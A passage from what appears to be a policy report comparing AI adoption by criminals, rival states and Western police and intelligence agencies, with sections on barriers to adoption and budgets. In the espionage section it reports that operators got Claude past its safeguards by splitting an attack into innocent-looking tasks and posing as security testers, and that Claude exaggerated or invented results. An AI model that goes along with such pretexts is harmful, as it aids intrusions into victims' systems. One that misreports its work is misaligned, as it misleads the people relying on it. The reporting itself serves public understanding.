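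A year later there were more such cases, and the agents did more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated steps of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. (Some of those people worked for states, whose hacking is a separate subject.)

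The main criminal cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. One, a French-speaking operator, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a different break-in, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

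Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The ShinyHunters cases are weak evidence for this, because the collective was already dangerous. Europol describes a campaign the collective began in May 2025, which stole more than a billion customer records by tricking people into connecting a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account. Agents gave these thieves speed and cheap labour, which fits the forum finding that AI helps people who already have skills. Anthropic's better example is an activist hacker who used stolen access to AI models to keep up attacks on several victims. Even with AI, the operator with the 1.8 million apps carelessly left the address of one of his own servers exposed.

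Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they cannot show what share of criminals use agents. The company also sees only its own users, not anyone who uses a rival's model or runs an open one on their own computer, and it has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abusers. Its records are still better evidence of what agents can do in a real crime than an investigator's impression or a boast on a forum. Some experienced data thieves now hand most of an intrusion to agents. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether there are dozens or thousands of such groups, and the companies may not know either.

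### Why some crimes reward early use

Unreliable technology suits fraud because a failed attempt costs the criminal almost nothing. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 messages and ten people each pay $2,000, so it earns $20,000. A chatbot lets the gang send 300,000 messages but turns one in five into nonsense, which recipients delete. At the same response rate, the other 240,000 bring in 24 victims and $48,000, more than double the original income.

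A detective could not use a face-matching tool whose matches were wrong one time in five, because a wrong match could send officers to a stranger's door. The fraudster also doesn't need approval from a lawyer or procurement office and can start using a tool the same day. Police therefore take longer partly because they have to find out whether a tool is good enough for work in which mistakes hurt people.

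Criminals face obstacles too. Hughes and colleagues describe the underground as a harsh place for new technology because it has no outside investors, spreads knowledge poorly and carries a constant risk of arrest. AI companies ban accounts and tighten their safeguards, which works as a crude approval process for criminal users. Forum members looking for cheap access to Claude in 2026 also met a growing number of sellers who took their money and delivered nothing.

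Using AI early is less worthwhile when there are few targets or a failure would do serious damage. An intruder who runs faulty code inside a company's network may alert its defenders and lose weeks of work. One forum member didn't want to launch an AI-assisted attack without knowing how well it worked in practice, and a police technology officer would have much the same worry.

### The gap by type of crime

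Criminals are probably ahead in online fraud. Organised groups use language and voice models on victims every day, and there is no sign that police fraud teams use such models nearly as much in their investigations. But Burton's judgement that British police were badly equipped came more than a year before the PoliceAI centre opened, and nobody has repeated the assessment since. The lead is also easy to exaggerate, because most fraud already worked before chatbots existed.

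Offenders were clearly the first to use image generators for abuse imagery, which police have no reason to produce. Investigators need to separate synthetic images from real ones as fast as offenders produce them. They seem to be falling behind, since Europol reports that the growing volume is making victims harder to identify.

Data theft has changed the most in the past year. The groups in Anthropic's cases use AI agents for their core work, while American police agencies that have any AI may have nothing more advanced than a transcription tool. The average member of a cybercrime forum is much less sophisticated than those groups and uses AI about the way an ordinary programmer does.

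There is too little evidence to say whether ransomware groups are adopting AI faster than the police. Europol reports that groups that rent out ransomware are adding AI features to attract customers. But Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using AI to expand ransomware operations, and the FBI's 16 complaints are inconclusive.

The police are almost certainly ahead of burglars, car thieves and most violent offenders in adopting AI. Few of these offenders have any use for it, while many police forces have licence plate readers and some can run a suspect's picture through face-matching software.

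## Are rival states adopting AI faster?

Most of the public evidence on rival states is about China, and most of that is about its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA advertises for suppliers online, and its researchers discuss their problems in journals. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, discloses far less. The case that China is ahead is strongest for domestic surveillance and weakest for military uses.

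### Surveillance

China almost certainly uses AI to watch its own people far more than the United States or Britain does. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note in *China's Military AI Wish List* that most, and perhaps all, of China's large cities are full of cameras that can recognise people by their faces or their walk. They add that China has spent more on internal security than on defence in recent years.

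Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA's main job is external defence, but it also wants a lot of surveillance equipment. One request was for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for a tool to check what thousands of people, possibly the PLA's own staff, do online, including whether they gamble or use software that gets round internet censorship.

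American and British agencies are not trying to match China's use of face-recognition cameras, and China's lead hurts them mainly abroad. A CIA officer meeting a source in Shanghai has to avoid being identified by the cameras there, and buying more face-matching software for the FBI would not help with that.

### Espionage

The best-documented case of state spying with AI is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

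A person chose each target and entered it into a system the group had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system split the attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the main decisions: whether to attack, which stolen logins to use and what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack.

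Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but this measures labour rather than success. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a skilled human team would have broken into. The campaign is good evidence that AI reduced the human labour needed for this kind of spying, but only weak evidence that it made the spying more effective.

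The group combined an AI product from Anthropic, an American company, with mostly open-source hacking tools. It didn't need Chinese AI and could start work as soon as it had accounts, but Anthropic could see what it was doing. The company spent the next ten days investigating and banned the accounts as it found them.

Chinese operators have used OpenAI's models too. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, discusses an OpenAI report on this in *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025). Chinese services already use online platforms to approach officials, soldiers and academics as possible sources. The think tank argues that commercial AI can make these operations faster and larger, but says only that it will "possibly" make them more successful.

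China may look ahead in AI-run espionage only because its hackers were caught. If the NSA had run a similar campaign against Chinese companies, no American AI firm would have published a report on it. Cyber Command's small AI budget for 2026 suggests the United States started slowly, but the NSA's spending is secret. Any lead the Chinese group had over other attackers was short, since within a year data thieves linked to ShinyHunters were using AI agents to carry out most of their intrusions.

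### Analysis

Using AI to make sense of intelligence is harder to observe than using it to steal data. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchasing records of the PLA and China's defence industry, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three were likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work. One buyer wanted a model to analyse internet data and write reports, another wanted early warning of disease outbreaks, and the third, a state shipbuilder's research institute, wanted help processing scientific and technical documents. Fifteen more projects may have been for intelligence, but the records were too vague to tell.

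The PLA moved quickly on DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 language model in January 2025. DeepSeek first appeared in the purchasing records in February, and Haver counted more than 150 mentions by late May, some of them repeats. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil that December. But a mention in a tender comes well before use, while GenAI.mil had users from its first month, so the gap does not show that Chinese officers had a good chatbot ten months before American ones.

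Suppliers claim that adoption has gone further. TRS, a Chinese data company, says that several defence bodies use its intelligence model and that its open-source intelligence business gained 90 defence customers in 2024. That business earned about $3.4 million that year, so even if all of it came from the new customers, they paid less than $40,000 each on average. That is enough for a trial or a subscription, but not to rebuild an intelligence service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that another Chinese firm boasted in early 2026 that it had used ship and flight data to track more than 100 US warships in a few days. US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate American stealth communications, though one worried about the intent.

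Chinese military developers rely heavily on American work. PLA patent applications refer to models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of American models, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*. PLA researchers also study how the US military uses generative AI, including a 2023 project on open-source intelligence. The PLA is behaving like a fast follower, letting others try a technology first and then copying what works. A fast follower will not have the best models, but it could still put good ones to use before the country that invented them does.

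There is no sign that China has adopted AI faster than the United States in intelligence analysis. The CIA, with its 300 AI projects and its first AI-generated report, looks at least as far along as the PLA. But neither side publishes how many analysts use a model every week, and the Ministry of State Security could be well ahead of the PLA without outsiders knowing.

### Military use

The PLA's requests cover almost every military use of AI. It has asked for software to find submarines by sound, work out satellites' orbits, assess bomb damage and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One buyer wanted a system based on DeepSeek to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

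Many of the PLA's requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues think this shows that the army is experimenting widely and wants to learn fast, and that Washington should take it as a reason to reform its own buying. The deadlines probably make the PLA look faster than it is, because they leave out the time to write a request, choose a supplier and train units afterwards. Most budgets were also small. The researchers say they cannot tell from the requests whether any of the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them, and their collection includes no secret tenders. War on the Rocks points out that analysts also largely have to infer how the PLA's new systems fit into its strategy, because there are so few authoritative sources.

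Chinese experts have tended to think the United States is ahead. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI. Authors from a naval academy complained that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others wrote that the PLA's services struggled to share data. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had little combat data to train models on, and its exercises were a poor substitute.

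Many of the authors also distrusted the technology. They worried that commanders would not believe a model's recommendations without an explanation, and that unreliable weapons could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war by accident. American officers have similar worries, so distrust probably slows adoption on both sides.

These articles are old, and the Chinese specialists who wrote them may not have known about secret programmes. They may have played down problems because of censorship, or exaggerated them in the hope of research money. But they were writing for other Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead foreigners. Another CSET study of Chinese journals also disputes that the US military is behind the PLA in adopting AI. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes two more obstacles, dependence on foreign chips and a possible shortage of skilled staff.

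The Pentagon also considers the United States ahead. In its January strategy, the Department of War tells the US military to "build on its lead", which it dates to President Trump's first term. Hegseth had a political reason to credit the president, but he also claims an advantage in "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations, which the Chinese authors said China lacked.

The United States is probably ahead in military use, mainly because it has used Maven in a real war, but its lead is in a fairly narrow field. Steckler finds that American military AI still mostly helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. China may also have closed some of the gap since 2024, the last year covered by the published requests.

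Russia has the combat experience that China lacks. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, mostly small drones that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Many of these now have some AI to improve their chances of completing a mission, but Steckler reports that the vast majority are far from autonomous. Jamming can cut the radio link between drone and pilot. A drone that could navigate by itself would solve this problem, but a growing number instead trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Russia has adopted cheap drones quickly, but this is weak evidence that it is adopting AI quickly. There is too little public evidence to say how much AI its intelligence services use.

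### Fewer laws, other limits

Surveillance is the best evidence for Zegart's argument that freedom from legal limits gives rivals an advantage. But mistakes in surveillance do the state very little harm. Someone misidentified by a Chinese camera has little hope of winning a lawsuit, so the police can tolerate a poor tool. In intelligence and war, a wrong answer hurts the state that relied on it, so China's generals have as much need as America's to know whether a model works.

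The Communist Party's controls also limit China's use of AI. Its rules on generative AI put some information off limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could undermine the party's ideological leadership of intelligence work. Haver points out that the obvious remedy, training a model to agree with the party, could make analysis less objective. In the PLA, political commissars rank equally with commanders. Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military, told The Washington Times (2025) that this may slow decisions made with AI, and called the PLA's use of the technology "spotty".

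The PLA's procurement is only partly closed. Many of its requests accept only companies that have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new firms, whereas the Pentagon has a unit whose job includes working with start-ups. But the PLA publishes its requests partly to reach companies outside the state arms industry, and CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes how it draws on private firms and universities.

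Fear may do more damage than any of these rules. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals. This left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with two of its seven members, Xi Jinping and a career disciplinary officer. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will overstate their units' readiness. A planning system that learns from their reports will give Xi the same false picture, with the added authority of a computer. Systems that work from sonar or satellite images would be much less affected.

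Lim's evidence for this is suggestive. New military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results. The PLA's official newspaper used the phrase "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, though the increase could reflect a campaign against fabrication rather than more of it. No outsider has shown that false reports have corrupted a Chinese military AI model. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, interprets the pattern of the purges as mainly an attempt to improve readiness, which could make AI adoption easier later. It also finds that many key posts are empty or held by less experienced officers.

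The purges could even speed up adoption. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persists, China's leaders may turn to AI for command to bypass disloyal officers. The PLA's newspaper opposes this. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that said a human commander must have the final say and 153 in 2025, although the newspaper's coverage of AI grew almost as fast. If Xi overrules that position, China could be the first to adopt AI for high command and make worse decisions as a result.

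## Why do police and intelligence agencies find it hard to change how they work?

China's army has trouble adopting AI even though no privacy law or free press holds it back. Large organisations can also be slow to change for internal reasons. Political scientists have offered several explanations, which differ on when an agency will adopt a new tool.

### Goals that nobody can measure

In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that public agencies face three limits: they cannot keep the money they save, they cannot hire, dismiss and buy as they like, and they have to pursue goals that other people set. Their managers therefore pay more attention to the limits than to the work. Wilson used these limits to explain why, in the 1980s, the office that issued driving licences in Watertown, Massachusetts, was slow and bad-tempered while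 the nearby McDonald's was quick and friendly. He argued that red tape could not explain the difference, since McDonald's had a 600-page manual and regulated its staff far more closely.

A police chief has weaker reasons than a company to adopt a tool that saves labor. If an AI transcription tool saved 10,000 hours of typing a year, a company could turn those hours into profit. A police chief would get no bonus, and the city council might respond by cutting the force's budget.

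Police forces also find it hard to tell whether a tool has worked. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, wrote that the police have no "real" measure of overall success, because crime can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with them. A bank can compare its fraud losses before and after it installs a new model, but a force whose burglary rate falls by 5 percent after it buys crime-prediction software cannot tell whether the software, the weather or the arrest of one prolific burglar caused the fall. Suppliers' figures may not help. An agency at the National Policing Institute's San Francisco meeting checked the data behind one supplier's claims of success and found a basic flaw in the method.

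If unclear goals were the main obstacle, agencies would adopt AI first for work whose results are easy to measure, such as paperwork. The evidence for this is mixed. The police forces that had the least trouble with AI began with administrative tasks, according to the institute, but most of the AI the Justice Department has deployed is for law enforcement. Some investigative tasks are also easy to measure, such as reading number plates, where police can check how often a program is correct. Wilson himself wanted the police to measure small things, such as the state of one neighbourhood before and after they tried something new.

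### Blame

In his book *Bureaucracy*, Wilson wrote that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but can easily lose them if someone makes the case that officers abused a citizen or beat a prisoner. The blogger who quoted this passage in *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) suspected that chiefs had since become more answerable for crime figures. If so, the pressure on them is now less one-sided, though a scandal can still end a career in a week, far less than the months a rise in crime takes to show.

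Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, built a general theory on this imbalance. In *The Blame Game*, quoted in a review on an LSE blog, he wrote that "potential losses are commonly weighted more heavily than equivalent gains". His earlier paper, *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (2002), drew on the political scientist Kent Weaver's 1986 work on how politicians try to avoid blame.

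Imagine a face-matching tool that helps a force solve 30 more burglaries a year and also leads to one wrongful arrest. If the force rejects the tool, the 30 victims never find out that it could have helped them. If the force buys it, the man it wrongly arrests has a name, a lawyer and a story for the local paper. A chief who wants to avoid blame will turn the tool down, whether or not the public would have accepted the trade. (It might not have, because a wrongful arrest is a serious harm.)

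The best direct test among Hood's own studies gives modest support to the theory that organisations act to prevent blame. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) examined how six British systems for regulating risks responded to demands for more openness. Only half of them had come under much pressure. Their responses varied, and the overall pattern partly fitted the theory. The study did not deal with new technology.

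The instinct to avoid blame, which can slow agencies down, should make them adopt AI quickly if their superiors start to punish them for not using it. This seems to have happened at the Pentagon, where Pete Hegseth demanded an "AI-first" force and GenAI.mil gained well over a million users in six months. Government technologists also told Brookings that White House directives, under both Biden and Trump, had given them cover to try new things. But officials who adopt AI to avoid blame only need to be seen using it.

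### Resistance to reform

Amy Zegart studied why intelligence agencies resist reform long before she wrote about AI. For her book *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence that commissions and other studies made in the decade before the September 2001 attacks. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268.

Zegart attributed this to the agencies' habits and career incentives, to politicians who win few votes by reforming intelligence agencies, and to a system of government that gives opponents many chances to block a change. But agencies can ignore advice for reasons other than resistance to change. Some of the 340 recommendations may have been bad ideas, and others would have cost money when budgets were tight.

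Events after the attacks partly support her. In 2004 Congress created the office of the Director of National Intelligence to make the agencies work together, but twenty years later the FBI could not carry out ten of the legal provisions on AI until that office acted. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that, among other things, the Director's office had not yet written a plan for recruiting AI staff.

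### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out his theory of adoption capacity in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory uses two variables to predict how fast a new way of fighting will spread: its cost, which depends partly on whether civilians buy the same technology, and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Horowitz expected change to be hardest for organisations that are old, define their job narrowly or spend little on experiments.

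An innovation can be expensive without requiring much organisational change, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but did not require armed forces to reorganise completely, so a rich state could adopt them fairly easily. Aircraft carriers required both money and new skills at every level, and few navies managed to adopt them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet many younger groups adopted it while the Provisional IRA, which had its own well-practised methods, did not.

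On this theory, AI is several innovations that should spread at different speeds. Chatbots should spread fast, as they did on GenAI.mil, because they are cheap per user and an analyst can use one to tidy a memo without asking anyone else to change. Rebuilding investigations around AI agents should spread slowly, even where the software is free, because it would change who does what, who checks the work and who answers for mistakes. A new gang of data thieves should also adopt agents sooner than either the police or a long-established crime family.

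Horowitz developed the theory mainly to explain how states adopt expensive military innovations. It applies less well to a small police department, for which even cheap software may be a large purchase. It fits the FBI better. Bureau staff told the auditors that the FBI, unlike some other intelligence agencies, had no research and development budget for trying out new systems.

### The barriers in the armed forces

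Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight overlapping groups. His main example is autonomous drones, so some obstacles have little to do with the work of detectives or intelligence analysts.

| Barrier | Example from drones | Does it apply to police and intelligence software? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power | Partly: weight doesn't matter, but models still make mistakes |
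| Culture | The Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Yes |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of one weapon | Yes |
| Politics | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Partly: councils and AI companies can block a tool |
| Industry | American makers depend on Chinese batteries and minerals | Hardly, apart from the need for data centres |
| Testing | A robot helicopter needed six years from first flight to clearance | Yes, though software costs less to test |
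| Integration | Crews were too busy to manage a drone as well | Yes |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Yes for arrests and searches, much less for drafting |

The technical problem of people deliberately fooling AI systems carries over to police and intelligence work better than the table suggests. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Criminals and spies have just as much reason to learn what a police or intelligence system fails to detect.

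Steckler's most detailed example of culture comes from his time as an Army aviation officer. In Iraq in 2006, a brigade paired drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander said that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs standard with the Shadow drone, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left the Shadow behind when they went to war. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to pairing the aircraft, and kept the programme going until 2025.

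Infantry units had found the same drone useful for looking over the next hill. The drone suited one organisation and not the other, as Horowitz's theory would predict. The Army's mistake was to adopt something unsuitable rather than to refuse to innovate. It then couldn't stop, because officers earned promotion by reporting success and had few ways to report failure. Police forces and intelligence agencies with similar incentives could find it as hard to drop a bad AI tool as to adopt a good one.

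Trust also matters at the last step, when people decide whether to use a tool they have been given. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update that the Navy had already bought and sent to the ship, because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. A detective who distrusts an AI tool can ignore it much more easily.

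Culture may be a smaller problem in police stations than in Army aviation. One agency at the San Francisco meeting first gave AI to the staff with the most paperwork. Its union had arranged meetings to object, but stopped attending once members found that the tools made their work easier. Officers elsewhere were using chatbots without permission, which suggests that they were not averse to change.

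Steckler's evidence is his own experience and interviews, so he can show that each barrier exists but not how much delay it causes. He expects a major war to remove many of these barriers. Ukraine's leaders resisted cheap drones until pressure from the front line changed their minds, and the country cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Police forces and intelligence agencies seldom get such a clear signal. A police force that is falling behind fraudsters sees more unsolved cases, but those could have many other causes.

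### Technical staff

The Justice Department's chief AI officer told the 2024 auditors that finding and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest difficulty with AI. The department pays far less than private industry. A young lawyer may accept low pay to do work that exists only in government, but everyday IT work is much the same everywhere. The pay gap is partly the department's own choice, since by his account it had not used all its legal powers to attract such staff, while other agencies had set up a separate pay scale for cybersecurity jobs.

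FBI staff said that many people with the right skills cannot pass the bureau's background checks. They also said that staff who are not agents have fewer chances of promotion, so a gifted data scientist may have to choose between being promoted and staying in their speciality. The Army has the same problem. Steckler reports that officers who go through its AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole.

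These are mostly officials' opinions. The auditors gave no figures for vacancies, failed checks or the difference in pay. The DEA's intelligence office blamed a lack of money for its hiring problems, yet it had never tried to hire anyone from outside with AI experience.

The shortage of AI specialists extends beyond security agencies. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3 percent of them mentioned AI. AI advertisements rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but agencies posted only 160 for full-time AI experts between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026. The government also cut its workforce in 2025, when many AI specialists were still on probation and easy to fire.

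Agencies make up for missing staff by hiring contractors. Where agencies said who had built their AI, contractors helped build 72 percent of the fully deployed uses. Hood's theory would explain this as a way to have somebody else to blame, but a lack of programmers explains it just as well. An agency with no experts of its own struggles to check the contractor's work.

### Old systems, poor data and classification

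AI works best with records that computers can read and that mean the same thing in every office. Officials at the FBI and the DEA told the auditors that they needed better data and more modern systems before they could make full use of AI. Old software is hard to connect to new tools and often cannot process very large datasets. It also costs a lot to maintain, which leaves less money to replace it.

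Data errors can begin when an officer fills in a form. A participant in San Francisco said that what police academies teach recruits does not match the categories in the national crime-reporting system, so errors accumulate. Suppose half of a force's officers record the theft of tools from a van as vehicle crime and the other half record it as theft from a business. A model that searches only vehicle crime for a gang of tool thieves will miss half the cases, however good it is. The US Army has similar problems. In 2024 the manager of one of its AI projects said its data was "spread out all over the place" and had no labels.

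Classification adds a difficulty that hospitals and banks do not have. The FBI works at three levels of secrecy, and agencies generally keep each level on a separate computer network. An analyst may want to check a name from a secret intelligence report against ordinary criminal files. The agency can copy those files up to the secret network if someone builds and maintains the link, but the analyst cannot send the answer down to a detective until an authorized person has reviewed it.

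An AI model has to run on the same network as the data it uses, so an agency that wants the same chatbot at all three levels must install it three times. It must also bring each new version into the closed networks and check it again. A model trained on secret records may itself be secret, because a user might get it to repeat them. FBI staff told the auditors that moving data and AI tools between levels was complicated and needed extra money, but the audit does not estimate the cost or the delay.

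One reason agencies keep files separate is to limit what a spy on their own staff can find. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's own case database to see whether anyone was investigating him. An AI tool that answered any question from every file would have made that easier.

### Many small police forces

For most American police departments, small size is a more basic problem than secrecy. Suppose a proper test of an AI tool costs $50,000. That is $10 per officer in a force of 5,000, but $2,500 in a force of 20. The small force will probably skip the test and rely on the vendor's claims.

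The San Diego County Sheriff's Office, a large agency, hired an AI engineer around 2019, worked with a local university and built a technology team of about 80 people. An intern made a number-plate reader that runs on equipment already in the patrol cars. The team also keeps ownership of the agency's data and writes performance targets into suppliers' contracts. A department with 30 officers cannot copy this because it could not staff a technology team of that size.

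The National Policing Institute found that the agencies at its meeting were all trying to solve the same problems separately, with no shared standards. Solutions don't transfer easily between forces, and a force can repeat a mistake that another has already made. Independence does let thousands of departments try different things, and a bad choice affects only one of them. But other forces benefit from those experiments only if somebody publishes the results.

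The 43 forces of England and Wales are generally big enough to employ technicians, but they have long run many of their own systems. In 2002 a school caretaker murdered two girls in Soham, Cambridgeshire. The police check for his job had not revealed a string of earlier allegations of sexual offences against him in Humberside. Sir Michael Bichard's official inquiry found serious failings in how Humberside Police kept and used its records. In 2004 he recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence, but the Police National Database did not open until 2011.

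Britain is now trying to do the expensive part of adopting AI once for all its police forces. In its first year, the PoliceAI centre is running trials in up to ten forces, mainly to sort and summarise digital evidence, and it plans to reach all 43 by 2027. It has promised independent tests of each model for accuracy and bias. The technology is forecast to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers a year, or about 70 per force. Forces will see that benefit only if the tools work with the different records systems they already have.

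### The Virtual Case File

The FBI needed something like its Virtual Case File, which was not itself AI, before any AI could search its investigations properly. In 2000 agents still depended on paper files and a clumsy database that many of them avoided. Late that year Congress approved about $380 million for Trilogy, a programme to give the bureau new computers, a new network and better software. The FBI hired a contractor, SAIC, to write the software in June 2001.

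After the attacks that September, the FBI decided to replace the old database entirely, and sooner. SAIC delivered the Virtual Case File in December 2003, but the bureau rejected it because it had so many faults. The FBI tested a reduced version in New Orleans and gave up on the project in 2005. It had put about $170 million into the Virtual Case File and expected to lose roughly $105 million of that. Trilogy's total cost had grown to $581 million, although the computers and the network were delivered.

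In February 2005, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had signed the Trilogy contract before it knew what it wanted, and had kept changing its requirements. The FBI had no overall plan of how its computer systems fitted together. Trilogy went through 15 senior technology managers, five of them permanent or acting chief information officers. The inspector general also criticised the unrealistic schedule and a contract that gave the FBI too little control.

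A committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, had foreseen some of these problems. In May 2004 it warned the FBI not to switch every office to the new system at once, because agents would have nothing to go back to if the software failed.

Congress kept providing money, so funding was not the main obstacle. In Horowitz's terms, the FBI could afford the system but could not organise itself to build and use it. Wilson's point about goals also fits, because the bureau's main task was shifting from solving crimes to preventing terrorism while SAIC was writing the code. Hood's theory applies only in reverse, because the FBI's poor handling of information was a scandal after the attacks, and fear of blame pushed the bureau towards haste. The inspector general did not list privacy law or ethics reviews among the main causes.

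The second attempt also went badly at first. The FBI hired Lockheed Martin in 2006 to build a replacement named Sentinel, but the project fell behind schedule, and the FBI took over most of the work in 2010. A smaller team then wrote the software in short stages and showed each one to users. Sentinel went into service across the bureau in July 2012. The FBI still had the same kind of agents, secrets and pay scales as in 2005, so management probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

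### Causes that other organisations share

Charities would recognize most of these problems. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI specialists and technology leaders, most of them from environmental groups. Staff at the interviewees' organizations used AI individually, but scattered data, inertia, ethical problems, a lack of in-house experts and dependence on suppliers kept it from becoming normal practice. In San Francisco, American police leaders listed much the same obstacles.

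Research on governments has found similar problems. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies, asked 21 experts to check the results, and identified 13 kinds of problem, including poor data, old equipment and staff who know little about AI. They wrote that many of these affect organisations of any type. Neither study measured how long each problem delays adoption, so they cannot show whether the police face longer delays than other public bodies, such as tax offices.

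The problems that every large organisation shares can help to explain why a police force would adopt AI later than a fraud gang, but not why it would do so later than a hospital of the same size. A gang of ten criminals with laptops has no 30-year-old database to replace and no promotion system to redesign, so it can change how it works quickly.

Security clearances and classification are the clearest obstacles to change that are specific to security work, and they mainly affect intelligence agencies and national forces such as the FBI. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from others. An intelligence office may not know that another agency already has the tool it needs, whereas a hospital can read about another hospital's results in a journal. Police and intelligence agencies also need to test AI more carefully than most organisations because their mistakes can hurt people.

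Local police have few secrets of this kind, and many of their difficulties come from being small. A department with 30 officers could ease its staffing problem by sharing a technician with ten neighbouring departments, but that would not help an FBI analyst whose data sit on three separate networks.

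## How do budgets and buying rules slow AI down?

Even an agency with tidy data and willing staff has to find the money for an AI tool, buy it lawfully and get permission to run it. For a new tool in an American security agency, the ordinary process takes between two and a little over three years, and most of that time goes on the budget.

### From request to daily use

Suppose an analyst at a US military intelligence agency asks in January 2026 for a tool that summarises foreign shipping records. The agency likes the idea but has no money set aside for it, so it has to include the tool in its next budget request.

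The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to study how the Pentagon plans and spends its money, proposed a simpler process. (PPBE stands for planning, programming, budgeting and execution.) Even under that process, leaders would settle their priorities by February of the year before the budget goes to Congress. If the request for the analyst's tool met the February 2026 deadline, Congress would see it in about February 2027. The money would arrive when the fiscal year began in October 2027, 20 months after the leaders agreed to ask for it.

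Congress often misses its budget deadline. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at the previous year's level and, as Breaking Defense noted, forbids new programmes. The armed forces were still under one when the commission reported in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. A similar delay would leave the analyst waiting until March 2028 for the agency to have money for a new programme.

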